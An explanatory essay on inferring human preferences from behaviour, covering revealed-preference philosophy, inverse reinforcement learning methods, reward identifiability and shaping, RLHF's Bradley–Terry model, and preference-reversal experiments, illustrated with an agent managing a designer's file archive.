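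Samuelson's original theory avoided this problem by assuming that consumers have perfect information about what they are choosing. Guala thinks adding beliefs to the theory is sensible, but that it abandons the aim of explaining behaviour without referring to the mind. An AI agent has no reason to adopt that aim, so it can ask the designer whether they think the backup is running, or check whether they have opened the warning that the backup stopped.

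### What a preference is

Economists and philosophers disagree about what choices are evidence of. On one view, a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this view to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who wrote in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that "Standard economics does not address mental processes". Many people have also attributed it to Samuelson, though some historians now doubt that he held it. An economist studying how a tax will affect rice sales may not need to know what buyers are thinking, and can test a claim about purchases against receipts.

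The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice and Welfare* (2012), holds that preferences are states of mind, whereas choices are actions. The main argument for this view is that the same preference leads to different actions when beliefs differ. People also have preferences about things they can never choose. For example, a person may prefer one lottery prize to another but cannot choose which one they win. When people ask someone which prize they would prefer, they usually expect the answer to report a preference the person already had, although someone who defines preferences by behaviour could count the answer as one more piece of behaviour.

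Guala rejects both views and describes preferences as "belief-dependent dispositions", a phrase he takes from Hausman. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, as salt tends to dissolve in water. People knew that salt was soluble long before they knew about ions, and an economist can know that someone avoids pepperoni pizza without knowing why. In Guala's example, Tony once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza. The first time he refuses another, he feels sick at the thought. The second time, he remembers the illness and decides against it, and by the third time he refuses out of habit. His preference is the same each time, but it has a different cause.

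A group's choices can be inconsistent even when each member has a consistent ranking. Guala describes a hiring committee that votes on candidates two at a time. Its three members rank them Smith, Jones, Brown; Brown, Smith, Jones; and Jones, Brown, Smith. Smith beats Jones by two votes to one, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith. The voting rule therefore gives the committee preferences that form a loop. A person comparing three cars by comfort, speed and price can end up with the same loop by always picking the car that wins on two of the three. The car buyer might avoid the loop by thinking more clearly, but the committee would have to change its rules.

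Some philosophers reply that anything that plays the right part in guiding action counts as a mental state, which would make the committee's preferences mental too. Guala thinks this reply settles little, since no single science of the mind explains the choices of people, committees and hermit crabs. Others, including Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh, argue that economists often have good reasons to leave the causes of choice out of their models.

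For an agent acting for the designer, the difference matters most when circumstances change. Suppose the designer deleted old drafts every month while the backup was running, and still deletes them now that it has stopped. If their preference is just this pattern, the agent should keep deleting drafts. If it is a disposition that depends on what they believe, the agent can consider what they would do if they knew the backup had stopped, and the earlier deletions no longer show that they would be willing to lose the drafts.

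## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

A receipt records a single choice, but much of what people do makes sense only as part of a sequence. The designer spends an evening copying files to an archive disk so that the drive will have room for weeks. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain such a sequence.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). An observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of a Markov decision process, but not its reward function. The observer also knows the policy that someone follows, and must find a reward function for which that policy is optimal. In a more realistic version, the observer knows the policy only through recordings of what the person did.

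Copying a person's actions is of little use to an agent when the situation changes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where repeating an expert's exact path would not work because the traffic is different every time. An agent that has learned what the driver cares about, such as keeping a safe distance, can plan a new path.

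### Why zero reward always fits

If rewards depend only on the state, a policy is optimal when the person's action always leads to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

Here π(s) is the action the person takes in state s, P gives the transition probabilities, and V(s′) is the value of following the person's policy from state s′ onwards. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) derive this condition from the definition of an optimal policy. If every reward is zero, every V is zero too, and both sides of the condition are equal. Every action is then equally good, so zero reward fits any policy.

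Other rewards also fit the designer's behaviour. Suppose the designer archives when the drive is cluttered and otherwise waits, the discount factor is 0.9, and we ignore the evening spent copying. The condition then requires only that the archived state is at least as rewarding as the cluttered and deleted states. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0.7 for cluttered, archived and deleted would fit, and so would −5, −1 and −1.

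Ng and Russell choose the reward function under which the person's action is better than the next-best action by the widest margin. They limit the size of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten would otherwise widen the margin tenfold. They also penalise larger rewards. A computer can solve this problem efficiently.

For the designer's drive, let the three rewards be C, A and D. Waiting one more week before archiving loses 0.9 × (A − C), while deleting loses 9 × (A − D) because the designer can't undo it. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible margin between archiving now and the next-best choice is 1.8, with A = 1 and C = −1. Any D up to 0.8 gives the same margin. A small penalty on the size of the rewards then sets D to 0, although nothing the designer did shows that the deleted state is worth 0 rather than 0.7.

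### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way for an agent to perform as well as an expert without finding the expert's true reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane. The observer knows the features but not the weights. Adding up each feature over time, with the usual discounting, gives a policy's feature counts μ, and the policy's value is:

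value = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ

Two policies with the same feature counts have the same value whatever the weights are. An agent that matches the expert's counts therefore does as well as the expert, even if it is wrong about what the expert wanted.

The method takes the decision process without its reward function, the list of features and some demonstrations. It then works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and calculate its feature counts.
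2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, calculate its feature counts and return to step 2.

The process produces a collection of policies. A person can try them and pick a good one, or the agent can mix them to come close to the expert's feature counts. Abbeel and Ng proved that the process always stops, and calculated how many demonstrations are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. With 15 features and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula shows that about 19,000 demonstrations are enough to be 95 per cent sure of coming within a tenth of the largest possible value.

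In practice they needed far fewer. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the method produced a recognisable imitation every time. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the "nice" style, which avoided other cars, and +0.234 for the "nasty" style, which hit as many as possible. In a third style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars, crashing into all of them. The method gave the middle lane a weight of 0.81 and collisions only 0.01, correctly attributing the driving to a preference for the lane rather than for crashing. But the researchers chose the final policies by inspection, and their theory doesn't guarantee that the weights will be meaningful.

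Different policies can also have the same feature counts. Suppose the designer archives 70 per cent of finished jobs and deletes the rest. Abbeel and Ng mix policies by tossing a weighted coin once and then following the chosen policy throughout. The agent would have a 70 per cent chance of archiving every job and a 30 per cent chance of deleting every job. Its average feature counts would match the designer's, even though the designer never archives every job or deletes every job.

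### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing among the possibilities. Of all the ways to assign probabilities to paths that match the observed feature counts, they take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow. It favours no path for reasons that the data don't support. When actions have certain outcomes, this leads to:

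P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path)

Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable.

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights. It works backwards from the destination to find how probable each action is in each state, then forwards from the start to find how often the person would visit each state. These visit frequencies give the predicted feature counts. If real drivers make three left turns per trip and the predicted count is five, the algorithm lowers the weight on left turns and tries again. It stops when the predicted and observed counts match, which is also when the weights make the observed trips as probable as possible. Its output is a set of weights and a probability for every path.

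Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 12 weeks of location data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and they described each path with 22 counts, such as miles on interstates and the number of hard left turns. The model predicted the most likely route between each trip's start and end. On 7,403 trips not used to train it, the predicted route shared an average of 78.8 per cent of the actual route's distance, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. It matched at least nine-tenths of the distance on 53.0 per cent of the trips, against 43.1 per cent for the fastest-route model. Rawat and Rust describe the model as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths, but that figure is the average share of the distance it matched.

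### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy gives a single set of weights, which hides how many other reward functions would explain the behaviour almost as well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), keep them all and give each a probability. They use Bayes' rule as the designer's agent did when it found the archived projects, with a reward function in place of the goal:

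P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(reward) × exp(α × sum of Q(s, a) over the observed actions) / Z

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing the best action from then on. α measures how confident the observer is that the person chooses well. Z makes the probabilities of the possible actions add up to 1. The method's inputs are the decision process, the observed states and actions, α and a prior over reward functions. For example, if the observer expects a few goals and little that matters elsewhere, the prior can favour rewards that are very high in some states and low in the others.

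No one can list every reward function, so the algorithm samples them. It starts with a random one, proposes a small change, and calculates how much more or less probable the changed version is. It always accepts a more probable version and sometimes accepts a less probable one. Over many steps, this produces a large sample in which each reward function appears about in proportion to its probability. In simulations with up to 1,000 states, the average of the sample was substantially closer to the true reward than the reward inferred by Ng and Russell's method, even though the simulated agents behaved imperfectly.

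The Bayesian approach also makes the assumptions behind Ng and Russell's method explicit. If the person always acts optimally and the observer knows the whole policy, that method returns the most probable reward function under a prior in which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. The 0 for the designer's deleted state is an effect of this prior.

An agent can act on the sample by planning for the average reward function, which Ramachandran and Amir proved gives the smallest expected loss. But very good and very bad possibilities can cancel out in the average, so this carries the same risk as it did for the robot that encountered lava.

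### Three models of how people choose

Every IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour. Most research uses one of these:

| Behavioural model | Probability of action a in state s | Assumption about later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 1 for the action with the highest Q(s, a), 0 for the rest | The person always chooses the best action |
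| Boltzmann rationality | ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)) | The person always chooses the best action |
| Causal entropy maximisation | ∝ exp(β × Q_soft(s, a)) | The person's later choices are just as variable |

The rationality coefficient β has the same role as Ramachandran and Amir's α. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, they choose the best action more reliably. The optimality model assumes that the person always chooses a best action. Someone who archives some jobs and deletes others in the same situation must then value the two actions equally, so a single mistake can overturn a conclusion about which one they prefer. The other two models allow for mistakes.

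They differ in how they value what comes next. In Boltzmann rationality, a state is worth as much as the best action available there. In causal entropy maximisation, it is worth

V_soft(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q_soft(s, a))

which is higher when there are several good actions. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes connect two places, but two of them begin along the same road. Boltzmann rationality gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, because the driver chooses between two roads first. Causal entropy maximisation gives each route a third.

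"Causal" means that the model counts only the variability in the person's own choices, not the luck that follows. Ziebart's original method mixed the two when actions had uncertain outcomes. Suppose a short cut is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2, and the main road is always worth 0. The original method gives the short cut a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2, or about 3.8, against 1 for the main road, so it predicts that drivers will take the short cut 79 per cent of the time, as if they enjoyed the gamble. Ziebart's causal version, published in 2010, uses the short cut's average value of 0 and predicts an even split.

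### Tea and coffee

When there is only one choice to make, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation give the same formula. If someone can have tea or coffee each morning:

P(tea) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(tea) − R(coffee))))

If they pick tea 73 per cent of the time, rearranging the formula gives β × (R(tea) − R(coffee)) = log(0.73 / 0.27), which is about 1. The same choices could therefore come from a reward difference of 1 with a β of 1, a difference of 10 with a β of 0.1, or a difference of 0.1 with a β of 10. A difference of 10 would mean the person likes tea far more than coffee but often picks coffee by mistake, while a difference of 0.1 would mean they barely mind which they drink but respond strongly to small differences in reward.

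More mornings make the estimate of the product more precise. After 100 mornings, it probably lies between 0.6 and 1.5, and after 10,000 it probably lies between 0.95 and 1.04. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved a similar result for sequences of choices when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations cut it to about a tenth. However, they fix the equivalent of β beforehand, and observing more mornings can't determine β and the difference in reward separately.

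The product of β and the reward is enough to predict tomorrow's drink. Rewards can also be compared with each other if β stays the same. If the person picks tea and coffee equally often once coffee is 40p cheaper, tea is worth 40p more to them than coffee, whatever β is.

### The same formula in economics

Economists had reached this formula by another route. Daniel McFadden used it in 1973 to study single choices, such as which product to buy, and in 1987 John Rust extended it to sequences. Economists call these models dynamic discrete choice. They assume that the person always picks the best option, but that its value has a part the observer can't see:

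value of action a = Q_soft(s, a) + ε(a)

In the tea example, ε might be the person's mood that morning. If the ε's are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the tea formula gives the chance that tea has the higher total, with β equal to 1 divided by the spread of the moods. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the equivalence also holds for sequences. When their scales agree, the economists' model and causal entropy maximisation produce the same policy from the same reward function, so no record of behaviour can distinguish them.

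The two models explain the coffee mornings differently, though, which affects how an assistant should help. Suppose β is 1, tea is worth 1 and coffee 0. If coffee is a slip, the person gets 0.73 on average, and an assistant that always brings tea raises this to 1. If coffee suits the person's mood on those mornings, they already average log(e¹ + e⁰), or 1.31, because they have each drink when they would enjoy it more. Always bringing tea would lower this to 1.

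Rawat and John Rust favour the economists' explanation because it isn't clear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. But the economists' explanation also needs strong assumptions, such as that a person's moods are independent from one occasion to the next. Someone who goes off tea for a week violates that assumption.

Computer scientists mostly use the inferred reward function to train a machine, while economists use it to predict what people would do under conditions nobody has yet observed. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily that there was little past data to show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax. According to Rawat and Rust, the study's simulations showed that taxing new cars less and petrol more could leave most Danes better off, raise more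 revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

### Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a route recommender for Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The function reflects how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The recommender's routes were 16 to 24 per cent better on a measure of route quality.

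Route choice suits IRL unusually well. A map already lists the states and actions, and turning left at a junction nearly always leads to the same road. The destination of a completed trip is known, so the algorithm has to learn only what the traveller cared about on the way. Millions of people face similar choices every day, which helps to average out their mistakes. Researchers can also test the reward function easily by comparing the routes it recommends with the routes people actually take.

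The designer's drive has almost none of these advantages. Nobody has a map of every state the files could be in, and the designer clears them out only a few times a year. An agent could learn from thousands of other designers, but it would learn what designers usually want. Ziebart and colleagues similarly learned one set of weights for all 25 taxi drivers, though they suggested that observing a single driver could personalise the recommendations.

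### Choosing between two answers

Instead of waiting for someone to act, researchers can show them two options and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, relies on such comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Setting the number of options to two in Kang's choice formula, with β equal to 1, gives the model of their choices that developers commonly use, known as the Bradley–Terry model:

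P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score that a second AI system, the reward model, gives to each answer. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

If two answers score 3 and 2, the formula predicts that people will choose the first 73 per cent of the time, as in the tea and coffee example. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. With β fixed at 1, the scores also depend on how carefully people choose. If people read in a hurry and often pick the worse answer, the scores end up closer together, just as they would if the answers were almost equally good.

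Asking a person to compare options avoids some of the difficulties of watching them act. The observer knows exactly which options the person had, and no one has to model how each action changes the world. For example, an agent could show the designer one plan that deletes the old drafts and another that archives them. But the designer would be judging descriptions of the plans, not their results, and might choose deletion because they still believed the backup was running.

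## Why different rewards can explain the same behaviour

An observer who knows exactly how often the designer takes each action in every state, and who has the right behavioural model, may still be unable to tell which reward function the designer has. Researchers call this partial identifiability, because even unlimited data leave several reward functions possible.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the behaviour gives the same result. For example, an agent that only has to find the best policy can use any reward function that has the same best policy as the true one.

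Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Doubling every reward on the designer's drive, for example, raises the value of archiving from 7 to 14 and of deleting from 6.3 to 12.6, so archiving is still better. Adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 10, which doesn't change the ranking either, as long as the weeks continue whatever the agent does. If the task ended when the work was done, an extra 1 per step would give the agent a reason to work slowly.

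### Potential shaping

A third change is harder to spot. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced this change, potential shaping, in 1999 and proved that it never alters which policies are best. The reason becomes clear when the changes are added up along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

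(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so the two terms cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) is left. The person can't change the state they start in, so the value of every policy from that state shifts by the same amount.

On the designer's drive, let the archived state have a potential of 5 and the other two states a potential of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards become:

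| State | Action | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluttered | Archive | −2 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Cluttered | Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archived | Wait | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deleted | Wait | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The original rewards describe a designer who dislikes an evening of copying but does it to have room to work. The shaped rewards describe someone who enjoys the copying and cares half as much about the room. Staying in the archived state is worth 10 to the first designer and 5 to the second. Archiving is therefore worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 to the first and 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 to the second. Deleting is worth 6.3 to both.

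The two designers would make mistakes equally often, so their mistakes wouldn't reveal that their rewards differ. Kang shows in a short proof that shaping shifts the values of all the actions in a state equally, and the probability of choosing each action depends only on the differences between those values.

### When circumstances change

Now suppose the archive disk becomes unreliable, so that half of all attempts to copy the files fail and leave the drive cluttered. For the original designer, the value V of trying every week until it works satisfies:

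V = −2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V)

This gives a V of about 4.5. Deleting is still worth 6.3, so it is now the better choice.

An agent with the shaped reward would reach the same answer if the reward still depended on the next state. The reward is 2.5 for a successful copy, as before, and −2 for a failed one, because the drive is still cluttered and that state has a potential of 0. The value of archiving is again about 4.5.

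Many IRL methods, however, learn a reward that depends only on the state and the action. To write the shaped reward in this form, the observer has to average over the next states, using the transitions they have seen. On a reliable disk, the result is that archiving pays 2.5. The agent then applies this number to the unreliable disk and counts 2.5 for every attempt, including the failures:

V = 2.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × V)

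V is now about 8.6, so the agent keeps copying files to a failing disk week after week, even though the designer would rather have deleted them.

| Disk and reward | Archive | Delete | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, any of the rewards | 7 | 6.3 | Archive |
| Unreliable, original reward | 4.5 | 6.3 | Delete |
| Unreliable, shaped reward with next state | 4.5 | 6.3 | Delete |
| Unreliable, shaped reward without next state | 8.6 | 6.3 | Archive |

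Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes to a reward that preserve a person's preferences between all gambles over paths. This is why, when the reward depends on the next state, shaping does not change which behaviour is best under any transition probabilities.

An observer who has seen only the reliable disk still can't infer the reward for a failed copy, even if they keep track of the next state. No copy failed while they were watching, so that reward could be anything. Skalse and Abate call this kind of ambiguity S′-redistribution, which covers any change to the rewards for different next states that leaves the average reward for each action the same.

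A robot on a slippery grid shows how different rewards can explain the same behaviour. When the robot tries to go right, it is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of those three moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both reverse their signs for moves to the left and give 0 for moving straight up or down, they fit the same behaviour on the slippery grid. Once the floor is dry and the robot always moves in the direction it tries to go, it goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

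A new discount factor can change which choice is better even when the shaping includes the next state, because the potentials no longer cancel. With a discount factor of 0.8, deleting is still better under the original rewards. Under the shaped rewards, archiving is worth 2.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 4.5 and deleting only 2.8, so an agent that uses them would again archive when it should delete.

### What each behavioural model leaves unknown

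Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit when a person follows the causal entropy model. The observer can choose any number v(s) for the value of each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy π:

R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

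Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The drive has five rewards, one for each row of the table above, but the designer's behaviour supplies only two independent numbers. The probabilities of waiting, archiving and deleting a cluttered drive must add up to 1, and the other two states allow only one action. That leaves three numbers undetermined, one for each state. As Cao and colleagues explain, the policy shows how good an action is overall without separating its immediate reward from the value of the state it leads to.

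Skalse and Abate extended this to all three standard behavioural models and to rewards that depend on the next state:

| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that behaviour can't reveal | What every fitting reward gets right in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
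| Optimality | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | The best policies only |

The first two rows are for an observer who knows β and therefore the scale of the rewards. If the observer can't assume that the person is even roughly rational, many more rewards could explain the same behaviour.

People who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their rewards than people who never do. A perfectly rational designer with a reliable disk always archives, which fits a reward of 0.7 a week for the deleted state but also fits −5. If the disk then breaks altogether, the designer should delete the files under the first reward but leave them alone under the second. If the designer sometimes deletes by mistake, the observer can infer how bad deletion is from how rarely it happens. The optimality result also assumes that the observer sees every optimal action. If two actions are equally good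 and the person always takes the same one, the observer can't even be sure of finding all the best policies.

The last column of the table holds only while the environment stays the same. To measure the possible error in other environments, Skalse and Abate use a distance between two reward functions that is 0 when both rank all policies the same way and never exceeds 1. They prove that if the transitions change at all, even in a single state, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, as long as actions affect what happens next.

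These are worst cases, and the rewards that cause them can be very odd. It would be strange for a person to value going right at −1 and going diagonally right at 2. Skalse and Abate accept that an observer could rule such rewards out, for example by considering only simple reward functions, provided the true one is also simple. But the designer who enjoys copying files has a simple reward function, and the agent still gets it wrong when the disk starts to fail.

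### Watching the same person in different environments

An observer could tell the two designers apart by watching them use the unreliable disk. The one who dislikes copying would mostly delete, while the one who enjoys it would mostly keep archiving. Cao and colleagues prove that if someone has the same reward function in two environments that differ enough, their behaviour in both determines that function up to an added constant.

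The two environments differ enough to remove the ambiguity if shaping in one cannot produce the same change to the reward for each state and action as shaping in the other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in these terms, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient test.

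Making only the disk unreliable isn't enough to determine the designer's rewards. It shows whether the designer minds copying, but deleting works the same way in both environments, so the designer might hate pressing delete and love the empty drive, or enjoy pressing delete and care less about the drive. If deletion sometimes failed too, the two environments together would determine every reward up to a constant. Observing the designer at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 would also do this, because the discount factor changes how much all later rewards count.

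A deadline can have a similar effect. Suppose the designer is giving the computer away in two weeks and doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. In the final week, archiving has no later benefit, so only someone who enjoys copying would have a reason to do it. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour before a known deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the person can reach every state and their actions lead to varied enough paths.

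Two environments that barely differ would be of little use in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that when the equations linking the environments are nearly redundant, small errors in estimating the policies can become large errors in the reward. The designer's rewards must also stay the same, but they may change. Someone who has just lost a week's work to a bad disk might start to dislike copying because of the loss.

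### Choosing one reward when there is only one environment

When researchers observe behaviour in only one environment, they often settle the ambiguity by convention. Economists commonly fix the reward of one action in each state and measure the other rewards against it. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is enough to determine all the other rewards. In John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, the fixed action is replacing the engine, and its payoff is set in the model instead of estimated.

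Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because some reward of this form fits any behaviour the model allows. But a wrong fixed number can still mislead an agent. Suppose the observer sets the reward for waiting to 0 in all three states of the drive. The only reward that fits the behaviour is then 7 at the moment of archiving and 6.3 at the moment of deleting, with 0 afterwards. It predicts the designer's behaviour perfectly while the disk works. When half the copies fail, the value of archiving under this reward is 7 / 0.55, or about 12.7, and the reward favours archiving even more strongly than the shaped reward did.

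Another convention is to use a least-squares criterion to choose one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, as Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) do in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers then have a definite target and can calculate how quickly an estimate improves with more data. Belomestny and colleagues make clear that the chosen reward is only a representative of those that fit, and that the others remain just as possible.

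An observer can instead assume that rewards depend only on the state. On the reliable drive, with the causal entropy model, this would determine the rewards up to a constant, because waiting, archiving and deleting lead to three different states. Adversarial IRL uses this assumption to try to separate the reward from the shaping. Kang finds that the separation works only if each action's outcome is certain, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. The assumption would also be false for the designer, who minds spending the evening copying, regardless of the state it leads to.

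### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer can avoid relying on a convention by keeping all the rewards that fit the behaviour, known as the feasible reward set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to learn from several people who pursue the same goal imperfectly. For example, the designer might have two assistants, one who knows how to archive finished jobs and one who knows which temporary files are safe to delete, but neither clears the drive well alone.

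The observer sets a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of the best possible, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. If the limit for someone who deletes the files is 1, the observer can discard any reward under which deleting them is more than 1 worse than the best policy. These conditions are linear, so a computer can handle them efficiently, and they don't require a formula for how people make mistakes.

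Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues also prove that the remaining rewards can come close to those that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator behaves nearly optimally. This requires the demonstrators to cover enough different situations that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one of them would exceed their limit.

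One test of the feasible-set method used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that lead to other squares. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. Under the recovered reward, the truly best policy fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. With a maximum entropy method, which fits one reward to everyone's behaviour together, the shortfall only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. Such methods tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, and nearly all the demonstrators ignored any given portal. In a second test, a small language model learned to use five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each knew one. Once all five had contributed, the feasible-set method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time.

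Someone has to supply the limits, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know them. A limit that is too strict may lead the observer to discard the true reward, while one that is too loose leaves a large set of possible rewards. The set also always contains a reward that has the same value for everything, so the researchers still had to pick one reward to train a machine. They chose the one under which the demonstrators' behaviour scored furthest above a policy known to be poor.

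The method also works within one environment, so the designer who dislikes copying and the designer who enjoys it can both remain in the set. While the disk is reliable, an agent doesn't need to know which designer it is working for, since both want the files archived. Once copies start to fail, the best action depends on which reward is correct, and an agent that has kept both rewards can ask the designer whether they mind spending another evening copying files.

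## Whether people have stable preferences to infer

An agent that asks the designer whether they mind another evening of copying assumes that they have a settled answer, which any fair way of asking would reveal. But the designer might choose freeing the space over keeping the old drafts, then name a higher price for the drafts when asked to put a price on each. Psychologists have known since 1971 that people contradict themselves in this way.

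### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both paid about $3.95 on average. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each, either the least they would accept to give the bet up or the most they would pay to play it.

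Someone whose choices and prices come from the same ranking should put the higher price on the bet they chose. Many people did the opposite, usually in the same direction:

| Participants | Price they named | Payoffs | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher (% of pairs) | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Selling | Imaginary | 42.5 | 3.1 |
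| 66 students | Buying | Imaginary | 27.1 | 12.7 |
| 14 students | Selling | Real | 32.1 | 4.8 |

The 14 students had good reason to be careful. They went through the choices and the prices three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students afterwards and tried to talk them out of their reversals. If pointing out the inconsistency didn't work, the experimenter described a way to exploit it. Suppose someone would rather play the safer bet, but prices it at 300 points and the riskier one at 500. They will buy the riskier bet for 500 points, swap it for the safer one, and sell that for 300. They now have no bet and 200 fewer points, and the experimenter can start again. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing how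 they could lose points this way. The other two insisted that their original answers showed how they felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Results from the 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment support this. The more the riskier bet's prize exceeded the safer bet's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher, but the difference in prizes had no effect on which bet they chose. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not the prices they named.

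In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) say they designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Among people who chose the safer bet, 56 per cent priced the riskier one higher when nothing was at stake, and 70 per cent did so when they played for money. Playing for money clearly did not remove these reversals. Economists have since questioned whether it made them more common, because the percentage also depends on how many people choose the safer bet.

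Preference reversals are among the better replicated findings about choice. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them again among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including with bets that lose money on average. Collins and James (2015) describe the effect as robust to Grether and Plott's changes in method, but note that Grether and James Cox later made it less common. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied payments, repetition and feedback, both in markets and outside them.

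### The same outcome in different words

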